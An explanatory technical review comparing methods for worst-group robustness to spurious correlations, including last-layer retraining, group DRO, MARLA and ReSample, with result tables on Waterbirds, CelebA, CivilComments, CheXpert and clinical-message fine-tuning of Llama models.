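Much of the core signal on Waterbirds comes from pretraining. A pretrained ResNet-50 that had not been trained on the Waterbirds training set reached 88.2% with a new last layer. One trained on Waterbirds from random weights reached only 56%, so its features were poor. On CelebA, which has far more training images, the network trained from random weights reached 86%.

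Retraining the last layer also has limits when the features are good. Kirichenko and colleagues used images without their normal textures to try to make an image classifier rely more on shape and less on texture. When shape and texture suggested different answers, the original network followed shape 21% of the time. Retraining the last layer raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on the altered images raised it to 81%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

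### Missing groups

Group DRO coped fairly well when Sagawa and colleagues defined the CelebA groups by lipstick instead of gender, since the two are closely related. Leaving out a group altogether is more dangerous. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, consider a population with two or more groups and apply group DRO to all but one of them. They prove that for at least one choice of the omitted group, at least one of these statements is true:

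- The ERM model already minimises the highest loss among the remaining groups.
- Some model that minimises the highest loss among the remaining groups has a higher loss on the omitted group than the ERM model has.

With two groups, ERM minimises the weighted average of the two losses, so any model with a lower loss than ERM's on one group must have a higher loss on the other. In the earlier example with one parameter, ERM gave the small group B a loss of 2.73. If the researchers knew only about group A, group DRO would choose θ = 0, which is best for A and raises B's loss to 4.

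The result applies to exact minimisers of the expected loss. It does not show that every omitted group is harmed, or how large the harm is, so Gourabathina and colleagues also ran experiments with none, some or all of the groups known.

To test the case where only some groups are known, they used CivilComments, CheXpert (a collection of chest X-rays) and two sets of patient records. On CivilComments, they revealed one identity, such as Muslim, and tested on all identities. On CheXpert, they revealed either race or gender and tested on combinations of the two. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Their own method, MARLA, finds the directions in feature space where a frozen ERM network's likely errors concentrate and corrects the last layer only along those directions.

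| Known attribute | ERM | Last layer, balanced classes | Last layer, balanced groups | Group DRO | MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CivilComments, Black** | 48.0% | 62.8% | 66.5% | 66.7% | 66.1% |
| **CivilComments, LGBTQ** | 48.0% | 63.1% | 64.0% | 62.9% | 66.8% |
| **CivilComments, Muslim** | 48.0% | 61.5% | 64.1% | 63.3% | 65.2% |
| **CheXpert, race** | 41.7% | 71.1% | 63.9% | 69.6% | 73.4% |
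| **CheXpert, gender** | 41.7% | 71.2% | 63.4% | 70.0% | 73.3% |

Group DRO beat ERM by 15 to 28 points here, despite its incomplete groups, so the possible harm described in the proposition did not show up in these worst-group scores. But retraining the last layer with balanced classes did about as well on CheXpert and nearly as well on CivilComments, without any group labels in training. Many of the differences between the corrected models are smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 7 points for group DRO on CheXpert.

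When no groups were known, the researchers chose settings by accuracy on the worst class, and MARLA scored 90.1% on Waterbirds and 82.8% on CelebA. With all the group labels for validation, it reached only 90.7% and 85.0%. Other methods gained far more from the labels. Just Train Twice, which trains a second network with extra copies of the examples that the first got wrong, went from 71.2% to 86.7% on Waterbirds, though the higher figure comes from an earlier paper. How much group labels help in choosing a model therefore depends on the method and on the criterion used without them.

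The main comparison with all groups known did not include group DRO. Group DRO's earlier results of 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI are higher than MARLA's 85.0% and 69.6%. Gourabathina and colleagues accept that methods using group labels can be preferable when all the relevant groups are known.

### Eight images in a minority group

Group labels are less useful when a group has very few examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested this with 800 training images per dataset, including eight from each minority group. The validation set had two images from each minority group, so validation accuracy on a minority group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The researchers applied each correction to the same biased ResNet-18, which had not been pretrained.

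In the symmetric versions of these datasets, both classes have a minority group, and in the asymmetric versions only one does. The table gives worst-group test accuracy with the true group labels for some of the datasets.

| | Uncorrected | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coloured squares, symmetric** | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% |
| **Smiling faces, symmetric** | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% |
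| **Smiling faces, asymmetric** | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% |
| **Blond hair, asymmetric** | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% |
| **Cancer in tissue, asymmetric** | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% |
| **Ovarian follicles** | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

Group DRO did better on the worst group than last-layer retraining in seven of the nine datasets. This is the strongest case for updating the whole network, but the set-up put retraining at a disadvantage. The researchers had no held-out data to spare, so they refitted the last layer on 32 images from the network's training data. Retraining did better on the follicle dataset, where the smallest group had 93 training images. Group DRO also started from an already biased network, which is not how it is usually used.

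The results were also erratic. On the symmetric smiling faces, group DRO scored 4.8% with the true group labels and 40.8% with labels inferred by clustering explanations of the network's decisions. Only 20% of the images that the clustering put in one minority group belonged there, so the improvement cannot have come from better labels. The researchers blame the tiny validation groups, which made model selection unreliable.

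The most consistent method in the study generated altered images to fill the minority groups. It needs no group labels, but it does require checking whether each altered image still belongs to its original class, which these experiments did with a network trained on unbiased data.

### Benchmarks that rank the methods differently

The best method on one dataset can be among the worst on another. Bell and colleagues examined published results for 22 methods and found that last-layer retraining was the best on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, a dataset of objects in varied contexts. In their own experiments, the best method on Waterbirds was instead LISA, which trains on mixtures of examples from different groups.

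Bell and colleagues found that four methods combined high worst-group accuracy with little variation between datasets: group DRO, two simple forms of balancing called ReWeight and ReSample, and last-layer retraining with balanced classes. Group DRO was the best choice when they averaged over all the benchmarks, but ReSample was the best after they dropped MultiNLI and the other benchmarks that had failed their validity tests.

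They then compared the two choices on nine datasets, and ReSample was ahead on six.

| | Group DRO | ReSample |
|---|---|---|
| **CelebA** | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| **Waterbirds** | 84.8% | 85.6% |
| **CheXpert** | 71.8% | 74.2% |
| **CivilComments** | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| **MetaShift (cats and dogs)** | 75.9% | 80.0% |
| **NICO++** | 33.3% | 35.6% |

The average difference over the nine datasets is less than one point, and on three of them the two methods are within 0.2 points. This is weak evidence for preferring ReSample on accuracy, but it gives no reason to spend more resources on group DRO by default.

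Bell and colleagues suggest choosing the method that did best on the most similar benchmark. They treat two benchmarks as similar if reweighting improves on ERM's predictions for the worst group by a similar amount. On six of eight datasets, this approach did better than group DRO, which was the best method on average over all the benchmarks. It requires two trained models and group labels, so it can't be used when the groups are unknown.

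### Group DRO in fine-tuning language models

Fodeh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on clinical messages, a current application in which the groups differ greatly in size. The most common of the nine types of communication has 930 annotations and the rarest has 26. The models also had to assign one of 38 subtypes. The table gives F1 scores for the main types, with subtype scores in brackets. F1, which is out of 100, combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds.

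| Parameters | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 billion** | 77.9 (63.2) | 75.9 (61.9) | 77.8 (64.5) |
| **3 billion** | 78.9 (64.9) | 76.7 (63.6) | 80.0 (66.0) |
| **8 billion** | 78.6 (66.5) | 76.9 (64.3) | 79.8 (66.8) |
| **70 billion** | 79.2 (67.8) | 80.0 (68.7) | 81.5 (69.3) |

Standard group DRO helped only the largest model, and by less than a point. Fodeh and colleagues attribute its poor results on the smaller models to noise, because a batch may contain few or no examples from a rare group, which makes the group weights change erratically. Their version, STaR-DRO, averages each group's loss over many batches. It also never reduces a group's weight below the ordinary level, so the easier groups keep their full influence on training.

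STaR-DRO's gains over ordinary fine-tuning were mostly between one and two points, and the smallest model's score for the main types did not improve. The effect on individual groups was larger. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the validation loss fell for all nine types, and it halved, from 0.496 to 0.247, for messages in which patients act as partners in their care. This model was the only one the researchers fine-tuned with its weights compressed to four bits, so size may not be the only reason group DRO behaved differently there.
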